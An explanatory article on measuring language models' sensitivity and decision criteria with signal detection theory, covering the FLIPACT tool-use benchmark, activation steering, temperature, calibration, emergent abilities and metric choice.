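Forced-choice tasks need a different formula. When an observer compares two payments and picks the one that needs a question, the difference in evidence has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2. If the observer favours neither position, d' is √2 × z(proportion correct), so 80% correct gives a d' of 1.19. An unbiased observer who judges one payment at a time needs a d' of 1.68 to reach 80%. In forced choice, the same percentage correct means a higher d' when there are more options. In Cacioli's four-option quiz, a model with 80.4% correct had a d' of 1.91. Percentage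 correct is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity unless the report also gives the task.

### FLIPACT: deciding whether to act

The criterion measured on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. If many requests that don't warrant a tool come close to warranting one, a model will raise more false alarms and look readier to act than it would on a benchmark with clearer cases. In October 2026, Dong and colleagues introduced FLIPACT, a set of questions with a common scale of evidence for acting.

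Each question describes a physical problem and a tool, and the model must say whether using the tool is wise. The researchers express the problem as a number of steps away from normal, and the tool's effect as one to three steps in a given direction. A rule then computes the evidence score:

score = (distance from normal before) − (distance from normal after)

The correct answer is "Yes" if the score is positive. For example, a very dry room is two steps below normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2, while an industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3. In a dangerously wet room, three steps above normal, the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. These four questions form a matched quad. They all require the same knowledge of what the tools do and what each room needs, so a model that knows what a humidifier is for must still consider the room.

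Language models labelled the tools' properties, but the rule determined every answer. The main set has 1,880 questions, with equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers for each situation. A classifier that used only the words of the questions performed at chance, so the wording does not reveal the answers.

Dong and colleagues put the questions to 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a logistic curve to each model's share of "Yes" answers, using the slope as the model's sensitivity and the score at which the curve crosses 50% as its criterion. Of the 39 models that answered without reasoning first, 21 had a criterion that the data determined well. The table gives their median share of "Yes" answers.

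| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "Yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The models responded to the sign of the evidence but not its size. No model answered "Yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. The strength labels may have been somewhat imprecise, since a model from outside the project gave exactly the same label to only 67% of a sample of tools. But its labels were never more than one step from the originals, so labelling errors are unlikely to have hidden a large effect of size.

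The jump comes between −1 and 0, one step below the rule's boundary. Every question with a score of zero involves a slight overshoot, such as an ice bath for someone who is only slightly hot. The models accepted these actions about as often as helpful ones. Since the set has no other kind of zero-score question, we can't tell whether the models overlook small overshoots or the rule is too strict. The models usually declined to act when nothing was wrong, with a median of 8% "Yes" answers.

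A logistic curve describes such a step poorly. In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" answers never reached 50%, so the fitted criterion is a point that the data never crossed. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only its sign and its rank among the models. The criterion correlates almost perfectly (r = 0.999) with c divided by d', computed from the questions with positive and negative scores. The graded scale showed that the models ignore the size of the evidence, but it did not yield a true threshold.

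Of the 21 models, 18 were conservative, meaning that they said "Yes" less often than the rule warranted. Size did not determine the criterion, since two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Sensitivity did generally rise with size within a model family. Letting models reason before answering raised sensitivity in the four tested models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but in none of the larger ones. Several of the larger models instead became more willing to act.

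### Preferring the word "No"

The reversed questions that exposed some models' preference for the word "No" also allow an estimate of its size. Dong and colleagues used three such wordings, one of which asked whether using the tool was a mistake. If *t* is the model's reluctance to act and *b* its preference for "No", then

criterion with the usual wording = *t* + *b*

criterion with a reversed wording = *t* − *b*

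Half the sum of the two criteria gives the reluctance to act, *t*, and half their difference gives the preference for "No", *b*. Qwen3.5-9B had a criterion of +3.37 with the usual wording and an average of about −2.7 with the reversed wordings, so its reluctance to act was only 0.3 and its preference for "No" was 3.0. The same preference explained most of the apparent caution of two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B.

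Of the other twelve models in this test, seven stayed reluctant under all three reversed wordings. The remaining five gave answers that were mixed or could not be fitted reliably, although their average estimates of *t* were also positive. Most of the caution on FLIPACT therefore seems to be more than a preference for a particular word. JEV, which returns a probability instead of a word, was also conservative.

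The order of the options can matter as much as the wording. When Laubrock asked the untuned version of OLMo 2 whether short German chat messages came from a human or an AI, it answered "AI" for 89% of them with the options in one order and for none in the other. A criterion measured with a single prompt applies only to the model used with that prompt, so a developer who changes the prompt should measure the criterion again.

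### Does the criterion carry over to other tasks?

Dong and colleagues compared FLIPACT with four benchmarks that test when to act, using 18 models with reliable estimates. FLIPACT sensitivity correlated with d' on three of the four (0.67 to 0.70), but not on When2Tool, where models judge whether a task needs a tool.

A model's criterion on FLIPACT did not reliably carry over to other benchmarks. Its correlation with c was near zero on two benchmarks, 0.19 on When2Tool, and 0.51 on BFCL, a test of calling software functions. The BFCL correlation fell to 0.21 when the three models most ready to act were excluded. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, looked very reluctant to act on FLIPACT but called tools too readily on When2Call, with a c of −0.52. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant that is cautious in one kind of task will be cautious in another.

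### Moving the criterion by steering

Adding a vector to a model's activations, as in concept injection, can also change its criterion without retraining, a use called steering. Dong and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each model's "Yes" and "No" answers on FLIPACT from its activations. They then added the classifier's direction to the model's activations as it answered questions from When2Call. Mistral-Small-24B's call rate rose from 37% to 55%, and its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. For gemma-2-9b, which rarely called tools even when it should, the call rate rose from 24% to 29% and c fell from +0.78 to +0.59. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points in the five main models.

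The researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value, which partly explains why sensitivity stayed stable on When2Call. In a more convincing test, they chose the direction and strength on half of FLIPACT, using accuracy to pick the strength, and measured the effect on the other half. The criterion c fell from 0.75 to 0.42 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.57 to 0.39 in Qwen3.5-27B, while d' changed by no more than 0.03. Steering can therefore shift the criterion with almost no change in sensitivity, but it doesn't work on every model. Of 16 models steered on When2Call, 11 became significantly readier to act, and only four of those also passed every control, including a comparison with random directions of the same length.

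Dong and colleagues also made the change permanent in four models by training each to imitate its own steered version. Sensitivity on FLIPACT did not change significantly. On six other benchmarks, every result they could score shifted towards acting, though by only 0.04 to 0.07 on When2Call. A model's original criterion on FLIPACT is therefore a poor guide to its criterion on other benchmarks, but training that shifts one tends to shift the others in the same direction.

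The shift raised balanced accuracy by up to six points where the model had been too reluctant to act, but it lowered Mistral-Small-24B's by almost ten points on When2Tool, where that model already acted too readily. On FLIPACT, the shift changed sign when the researchers reversed the question, which means that much of it was a new preference for answering "Yes".

When variances are unequal, a shift in criterion alone can change d'. After this training, Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72 on QuestBench, where models judge whether they have enough information to answer, but its AUC fell slightly, by 0.012. The slope of its ROC curve in z-values was 1.42, whereas equal variances would give a slope of 1, so a shift in criterion alone had produced the apparent gain in sensitivity.

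On FLIPACT, training on the correct answers raised sensitivity, increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and moved the criterion close to zero. But the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

### Why temperature is not a pure criterion shift

Temperature seems a natural way to move a model's criterion, because it changes how the software turns the model's token scores into probabilities without changing the scores themselves. Cacioli tested this in March 2026 on three models: the instruction-tuned and untuned versions of Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. A correct answer counted as a signal trial and an incorrect one as a noise trial. The evidence was the average log-probability per token that the model gave to its own answer. High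 sensitivity therefore meant that a model gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

Raising the temperature shifted the criterion, but it also increased the AUC by between 0.07 and 0.15 for every model on both sets of questions. The AUC would have stayed constant if temperature had moved only the criterion. The untuned Llama model gained no knowledge, yet its AUC on one set rose from 0.75 to 0.86 as its accuracy fell from 59% to 34%.

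Changing a model's temperature changes the answers it generates, which are what the experiment classifies as signal or noise, whereas changing the payoffs in an experiment on people leaves the tone or image the same. At a high temperature, the model more often picks unlikely tokens, which can produce wrong answers with low probabilities. These errors are easy to separate from correct answers, so they raise the AUC. Higher temperatures also spread out the probabilities of the answers. Raising an assistant's temperature therefore changes what it does as well as how readily it responds.

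Scoring errors make the size of this effect uncertain. In a manual check of 1,200 scoring decisions, Cacioli found that the software had missed 30.1% of matches but wrongly accepted only 1.3%. Most misses occurred because the list of acceptable answers was incomplete or the model's answer was wordy. The software therefore counted some correct answers as wrong, which makes measured sensitivity too low. Cacioli argues that this happens equally at every temperature, so comparisons between temperatures remain valid, but did not measure the error rate at each one.

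Even a constant error rate could distort the comparison. Suppose the software marks 30% of correct answers wrong at every temperature. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, it marks 18 of them wrong, and these make up 31% of all the answers marked wrong. If only 35 are correct, it marks about 10 of them wrong, and these make up 14%. If the true AUC is 0.85 in both cases and the mismarked answers resemble other correct ones, the measured AUC would rise from 0.74 to 0.80. Scoring errors could therefore explain part of the rise that Cacioli attributes to temperature. Checking a sample by hand at each temperature would show how large that part is.

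The evidence is also imperfect, because a model's wrong answers can be more fluent than the reference answers. When Cacioli had the models assign probabilities to the reference answers, these usually scored no higher than the models' own wrong answers, but much higher than wrong answers chosen at random.

The z-transformed ROC curves had slopes well below 1 in all 42 conditions. At temperature 1, the slopes were between 0.54 and 0.63 for the tuned models and about 0.8 for the untuned one, close to the typical value for human recognition memory. Correct answers therefore varied more in probability than wrong ones, and a d' calculated from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates would have been unreliable. Measured with d<sub>a</sub>, the tuned and untuned Llama models had nearly the same sensitivity, 1.39 and 1.45, but their criteria differed by 0.48. In this pair, training as an assistant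 seems to have changed the criterion much more than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Answers that rank the evidence backwards

A negative d' means that an observer treats noise trials as more signal-like than signal trials. Laubrock found many negative values in November 2026, in the main experiment that followed the pilot with commercial models. Six open models, tested before and after their training as assistants, classified German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries as human or AI-generated. Laubrock used the difference in log-probability between the two answer words as the evidence and calculated d' as √2 × z(AUC).

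Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated AI from human texts well, with a median d' of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers did much worse. After training as an assistant, Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments. In random pairs of one AI and one human text, it rated the AI text as more AI-like only about 24% of the time.

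In most conditions the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, which bias alone could explain. But, as with GPT-5.4-mini in the pilot, bias can't explain a reversed ranking. The models must have treated some features of human writing as signs of AI. Most of the trained assistants treated long words, nouns and adjectives in the chats as signs of AI, although the AI-written chats in this collection used relatively more verbs.

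A rule that works for one kind of text can fail for another. When Laubrock applied a classifier trained on newspaper segments to the chats, the classifier also ranked them backwards. Laubrock then fine-tuned the untuned version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or together with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles. The table gives the d' of the model's answers after fine-tuning.

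| Texts judged | Conversations only | With labelled news articles |
|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

The training taught the model to use features that distinguish AI-written news, and some of those features point to the wrong answer in chats. This is good evidence that training can create a reversed ranking, but it doesn't prove that the developers' own training created one in the same way, because Laubrock's smaller version of that training, without the news labels, did not reproduce its effect.

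On average, training as an assistant lowered the d' of authorship judgments by 0.34, but raised it for negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The Apertus model, whose activations already distinguished true statements from false ones, went from a d' of −0.88 before this training to a perfect ranking afterwards. Training can therefore improve how a model uses information it already represents.

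A successful classifier trained on a model's activations shows only that the activations contain the information. A classifier that counted words separated the chats with a d' of 1.73, better than the typical classifier trained on activations. The differences were in the text itself, and a model can represent them in its activations without using them in its answer.

### Responding to a stated base rate

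If the user says that most payments today are fraudulent, the assistant should ask more readily. Laubrock tested this kind of adjustment by telling the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The odds of AI authorship are one to four in the first case and four to one in the second, so an ideal observer's odds for every text would be 16 times higher in the second case. Its log odds would rise by ln 16, or about 2.77.

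The untuned models shifted in the right direction, but by only 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. After training as assistants, five of the six shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, and the most extreme multiplied its odds by about 56,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still shifted too little.

These figures depend on treating the probabilities of the answer words as the model's beliefs about the text, which may not be justified. The trained assistants also gave more extreme probabilities in general. Relative to the spread of their judgments, their response to the base rate increased less, and in OLMo 3 Think it decreased. The shift also depended on wording, and naming the human share first reduced it in Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61.

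The stated base rate mainly affected the criterion, as signal detection theory predicts. In the 14 comparisons where the model did not give almost all texts the same answer, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d' in only three. A developer can therefore use a sentence about base rates to make an assistant more or less cautious, but has to measure the size of the effect.

### How well confidence tracks accuracy

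An assistant could also report how sure it is of each decision, so that the user checks only the doubtful ones. This works only if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. An observer who is better at a task tends to have more informative confidence, because the evidence for each decision is clearer. A direct comparison of two models' confidence may therefore reflect only which model is better at the task.

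A measure called meta-d' accounts for this. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d' gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information available for the decisions. If the payment assistant has a d' of 1.81 and a meta-d' of 1.27, its M-ratio is 0.7, so its confidence ratings reflect only part of that information.

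The M-ratio doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches the success rate. A model that outputs "100%" when it is right and "99%" when it is wrong separates its right and wrong answers perfectly, but the 99% would badly mislead a user.

*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted from it. After each judgment, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings were informative in every case, but less informative than the ideal.

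The correction matters because the model that makes the best judgments is not always the one whose confidence best reflects the evidence. In the speech-or-writing task, DeepSeek had the highest d', but GPT-5's M-ratio was 0.21 higher than DeepSeek's. In the deleted-word task, GPT-5's d' was more than twice that of either other model, but the differences in M-ratio were too uncertain to be of clear practical importance.

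An M-ratio from one task may not apply to another. Mistral's M-ratio differed by up to 0.20 between tasks, while those of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly. Servajean and Servajean also note that recent work has challenged the assumption that the M-ratio is independent of d' and of overall confidence. Their method also assumes equal variances, and Cacioli's results suggest that this is a poor assumption for some language-model tasks.

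### Do models grow more cautious when the risk rises?

In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. A cautious observer would then need stronger evidence before giving that answer. GPT-5 behaved this way in all three tasks. Its c was more than 0.6 from zero, and the sign depended on which answer was risky. For a payment assistant with a d' of 1.81, moving c from +0.6 to −0.6 would increase the share of unapproved payments it questions from 62% to 93%, and the share of approved payments it questions from 7% to 38%.

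DeepSeek and Mistral also generally shifted in the right direction, although a few changes were too small or uncertain to matter. By contrast, when Cacioli told small models to answer conservatively, their criteria moved by at most 0.11 and their sensitivity fell. The models and tasks both differed, so it isn't clear which explains the different results.

The warning about risk sometimes changed sensitivity as well as the criterion. GPT-5's d' differed by up to 41% between risk conditions in the deleted-word task, and by 18% in the speech-or-writing task. Dividing c by d' gave the same pattern of caution, so the shift in criterion was not just a side effect of the changes in d'. The experiment shows that these models can adjust their criterion to a stated risk. But they were only labelling sentences, and the prompt stated which answer was risky, whereas an agent that handles money would have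 to recognise the risk for itself.

The payment developer can test for that by including approved and unapproved payments at each amount. Suppose the assistant asks about 40% of unapproved $100 payments and 5% of approved ones, which gives a d' of 1.39 and a c of 0.95. If the rates at $10,000 are 90% and 40%, d' is 1.53 and c is −0.51, so the assistant has mainly become more cautious. If they are 90% and 5%, the hit rate has risen by the same amount, but d' is 2.93 and c is 0.18, so the assistant is much better at recognising which large payments need a question.

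## How the choice of metric can create or hide a threshold

An agent that pays an invoice may have to complete ten steps, from finding the right email to entering the account number. If it gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 0.9^10, or 35%, of payments. At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. A developer who counts only completed payments would see a 55-point jump when accuracy on each step improves by nine points, from 90% to 99%. The same count would hide earlier progress, since improving each step from 50% to 80% raises completed payments only from 0.1% to 11%.

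The number of steps also determines where the jump appears. The agent completes about half of its ten-step payments when each step succeeds 93% of the time, but it completes the same share of three-step payments when each step succeeds only 79% of the time. These figures are approximate because real agents repair some of their errors, and one error can cause another.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

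In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as abilities absent in small language models and present in large ones. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance, so measurements on small models don't predict the rise. Graphs of these abilities plot performance against model size, so each point represents a different observer, whereas in the payment test one observer receives different amounts.

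*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* tokens, then

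accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

As *p* rises smoothly with model size, the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly, but accuracy stays near zero and then climbs steeply. In the addition example, if each answer had three digits and errors were independent, the success rates per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%, which is a fairly steady rise on a logarithmic scale of model size.

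Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model that completes 0.1% of ten-step payments will probably score zero on a test of 100, the same score as a model that can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jumps became gradual improvements. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One required an exact match with the target text, and the other gave credit only if the correct option had the highest probability. They then produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing similar metrics, such as counting a set of images as correct only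 if the model classified every image in it correctly. They claimed that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models can't have them.

### Replies to the argument

Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. Berti and colleagues add that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. An answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They also object that the 2023 paper plots some of its smooth curves on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

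*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, illustrates the dispute with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks resemble the hurdle because one wrong step ruins the result. If the payment agent gets nine steps right but the account number wrong, the user gets no benefit. For such tasks, the sharp rise matters to users even if every component improves smoothly.

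These replies leave the mathematics of the 2023 argument intact, but they show that a smooth measure is valuable mainly if it helps predict the sharp one. Wei knew of no substantial evidence that smooth measures could do this, and also pointed to tasks where scores still jumped under partial credit.

Performance on multiple-choice tests has been difficult to predict from scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options, the share of questions with so high a correlation fell to about 40%, because the score then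 also depended on the wrong options. For example, if the probability of the correct answer rises from 10% to 20% while that of a wrong one rises from 5% to 25%, the model goes from getting the question right to getting it wrong. The Brier score, which squares the gap between each probability and the outcome, did not restore the correlation even though it is continuous.

Smooth measures help with some forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, which compared 25 sets of training data. In that comparison, probability-based scores made five benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. But choosing between training sets is easier than predicting when a new ability will appear.

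### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against pre-training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in its training text. On MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of exam questions, three models of different sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability of the correct option showed the same turning point as accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the turning point. The 2.2 figure applies only to models trained on the same data, split into tokens the same way.

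Chance in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the data order. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than those in training and a group that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size could see either a jump or a gradual rise, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained separate when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

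They found a similar split on MMLU when they reset the last layers of a model with half a billion parameters and retrained 80 copies. One group of copies scored near 0% because they had not learned to give a valid option, while the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. So much of the jump between the groups came from learning the answer format rather than the subject matter.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside the models. They followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. Larger models made the jump earlier on average. At the same point, the model learned which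 earlier tokens to attend to. When they copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the later performance. This is strong evidence of a real change inside the model, although the models were small and the main tests used single prompts.

Metric choice explains many reported jumps but not all, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes. A researcher who finds a jump can check it by rescoring the same outputs with a continuous measure and by adding test questions. If the jump remains, the researcher needs several training runs at each model size to tell whether size or chance caused it, and few developers can afford that for their largest models.

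### Base rates can reverse a ranking

The two payment assistants had equal d'. The first had 90% hits and 30% false alarms, and the second had 70% and 10%. They were equally accurate when half the payments were unapproved. If the share of unapproved payments changes, their accuracies differ, even though neither assistant has changed.

The same is true of F1, which combines the hit rate with precision, the share of the assistant's questions that concern unapproved payments:

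F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

| Share of payments unapproved | Accuracy: first | Accuracy: second | F1: first | F1: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 88% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 88% | 72% | 0.93 | 0.82 |

With 10% unapproved, the second assistant scores much better on both metrics. An assistant that never asked would score even higher on accuracy, at 90%. But in 1,000 payments, the first assistant lets 10 unapproved payments through and asks 270 needless questions, while the second lets 30 through and asks 90. If an unapproved payment harms the user more than nine needless questions do, the first assistant is the better choice despite its lower scores.

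F1 and d' disagreed in an experiment with 214 people reported in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026). Participants first read news statements with or without a visual aid, then marked biased words in new statements without the aid. A gauge showing the amount of bias significantly raised F1 but did not significantly raise d'. Highlighting the biased words raised both. Hinterreiter suggests that the gauge taught people how many words to mark without making them better at telling which words were biased. That would be a shift in criterion. However, the gauge group's average d' was higher, at 1.20 compared with 0.96 for people who had seen no aid. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a gain in sensitivity.

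### Too few trials and a fallible judge

Sample size limits how high d' can go. With the usual correction for perfect scores, an assistant that makes no errors on 15 unapproved and 15 approved payments has a hit rate of 15.5/16 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/16, which gives a d' of about 3.7. A perfect score on 400 payments of each kind gives about 6.0. An assistant with 8 misses and 8 false alarms in the larger test would get about 4.1, higher than the d' for a perfect score in the smaller test.

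A d' of 3.7 from the small test is also very imprecise. An unbiased assistant with a true d' of 2.4 would get all 30 payments right about once in 40 tests. The developer should report such a result as raw counts, 15 out of 15 and 0 out of 15, and compare the d' values of two assistants only if both had the same number of trials.

Errors in scoring usually make d' too low. Many developers use a second language model as a judge, for example to decide whether a reply asks the user for confirmation. Suppose an assistant asks about 95% of unapproved payments and 5% of approved ones, so its d' is 3.3. The judge misses 10% of the questions and reports a question in 5% of the replies that contain none. The measured rates are then

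hits: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 85.75%

false alarms: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%

These rates give a d' of about 2.4. Even a perfect assistant would get only 2.9 with this judge, so the test can't distinguish the best assistants from one another.

If the developer knows the judge's error rates from a sample checked by hand, the true rate can be estimated as

(measured rate − invented rate) / (1 − missed rate − invented rate)

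For the hits, this is (0.8575 − 0.05)/0.85, or 95%. The correction works only if the judge makes errors equally often on approved and unapproved payments. If the judge wrongly reports questions more often in replies about unapproved payments, for instance because those replies mention risk, an assistant with no sensitivity can appear to have some. The developer therefore needs to check samples of both kinds of reply.

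The answer key can also be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to search seven benchmarks for such errors. Stronger models agree with a correct key more often than weaker models do, so a key is probably wrong if they agree with it less often. Among the 200 most suspicious questions that were not merely matters of opinion, 95% were judged to have a wrong key. A language model judged this by combining the assessments of several strong models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

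Wrong answer keys lower the top of a response curve, just as lapses do. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, so a threshold for 99% success can't be measured.

### What each metric keeps and discards

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its success rate. To compute it, a developer groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of correct answers in that group. A low calibration error doesn't mean the confidence is useful. If 10% of payments are unapproved and the assistant gives every payment a 10% chance of being unapproved, its calibration error is zero, but these identical scores don't help the user choose which payments to check.

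AUC has the opposite weakness, because it measures only how well the scores rank the payments. Its average also includes criteria that no user would accept. For example, an assistant with an AUC of 0.90 and equal variances catches only about 30% of unapproved payments if the user tolerates needless questions on just 1% of approved ones.

| Metric | What it keeps | What it discards | When it misleads |
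|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct decisions in this test | The type of error and how close wrong answers were | The mix of cases differs in use, or a task needs many correct steps |
| F1 | Balance between hit rate and precision | Noise trials handled correctly | Tests have different base rates |
| AUC | How well the evidence ranks signal above noise | The criterion and the meaning of the scores as probabilities | Only a very low false-alarm rate is acceptable |
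| Calibration error | Match between confidence and success rate | Whether confidence separates right from wrong answers | The model gives similar confidence to every case |
| d' | Separation of signal from noise | The criterion | Variances are unequal, trials are few or the judge makes errors |
| Threshold | Stimulus level at a stated response rate, in the units of the stimulus | The slope and the lapse rate | The curve is shallow, reverses direction or combines different items |

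For the payment assistant, the threshold shows roughly when a user can expect a question, and the hit and false-alarm rates show how well the assistant chooses which payments to ask about. Accuracy is useful if the test has the same mix of payments as real use and misses and false alarms are equally harmful.

### Averages that hide sharp thresholds

The first payment assistant's curve had a shallow slope of 1.5 per factor of ten, so its probability of asking rose from 10% to 90% over an 850-fold range of amounts. The same counts could come from an assistant with a much steeper curve for each kind of request. Suppose every kind has a slope of 6, which takes the probability from 10% to 90% over roughly a fivefold range, but the thresholds differ:

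| Threshold | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 10% | 15% | 50% | 15% | 10% |

At $100, the assistant asks about almost all of the first 10% of requests and half of the next 15%, which together make up roughly 17.5% of all requests. The averages at the five amounts are 5%, 17.5%, 50%, 82.5% and 95%, almost exactly the shares in the original test. A user who only pays rent would find this assistant quite predictable, although the average curve makes it look unpredictable.

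To detect this, the developer can fit a separate curve to each kind of request and report the spread of thresholds alongside the typical slope. If there are too few trials to fit each curve separately, a model that estimates all the curves together and includes a distribution of thresholds is better than a single curve fitted to the totals.

Averaging over models can also hide a threshold. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy rose fairly gradually with model size, while the most common result jumped. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 open models. This is weak evidence against jumps in individual model families, because the combined curve would still rise gradually if each family jumped at a different size.

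The average failure rate across problems can follow a different mathematical law from the failure rate on each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially with *k*. But if *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average failure rate is 1/(*k* + 1). Increasing the number of attempts from 10 to 100 then reduces it only from about 9% to 1%, because the hardest problems remain unsolved.

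Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in small language models' results on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average followed a power law, as 1/(*k* + 1) nearly does. They proved that the shape of the average depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero. To predict the benefit of more attempts, a developer therefore needs the success rate on each problem as well as the average.

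### What a report should state

A reader can check a threshold, or recalculate it for a different use, if the report includes the following:

- **The curve.** The report should give the number of trials and positive responses at each stimulus level, along with the fitted formula, since another formula could give a different threshold.
- **The target probability.** "Asks at $1,000" could mean that the assistant asks half the time or nearly always.
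- **Intervals.** These should account for repeated runs of the same request.
- **Hit and false-alarm rates.** Reporting them as counts, such as 90 of 100 and 30 of 100, lets readers calculate accuracy and F1 for their own base rate and see how much a perfect score is worth.
- **The population of items.** Readers need to know who wrote the requests, which kinds they included, how many wordings there were and how much the threshold varied among them.
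- **The judge's errors.** The report should give the rates of missed and invented responses in a hand-checked sample, separately for signal and noise trials, and say whether the published figures have been corrected for them.

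## Perception and magnitude thresholds measured in neural networks

Vision is well suited to comparing neural networks with people because contrast, blur and size have physical units, and scientists have long measured human thresholds for them. Such comparisons have revealed weaknesses that benchmark scores did not show, but several published thresholds do not separate a model's sensitivity from its tendency to answer "yes".

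### Early experiments on image networks and a game-playing agent

*PsyPhy* tested five image-recognition networks, all trained on the same collection of photographs. For each class of object, the researchers started from the image the network recognised most confidently, so that any change could only make the task harder. They then altered that image in up to 200 small steps, for example by blurring it, changing its contrast, or rotating or shrinking the object in a rendered scene.

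In one task, the network had to match an image to one of two others. An object shrunk to 20% of its original size was still clearly visible, but every network's accuracy fell to about 60% or lower, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging accuracy over all images would have hidden this drop. In a harder task with 1,000 possible classes, accuracy fell quickly as contrast increased, but changed little as contrast decreased until the object was very faint. All five networks had similar curves, which suggested to the researchers that the shared training images mattered more than the differences in design.

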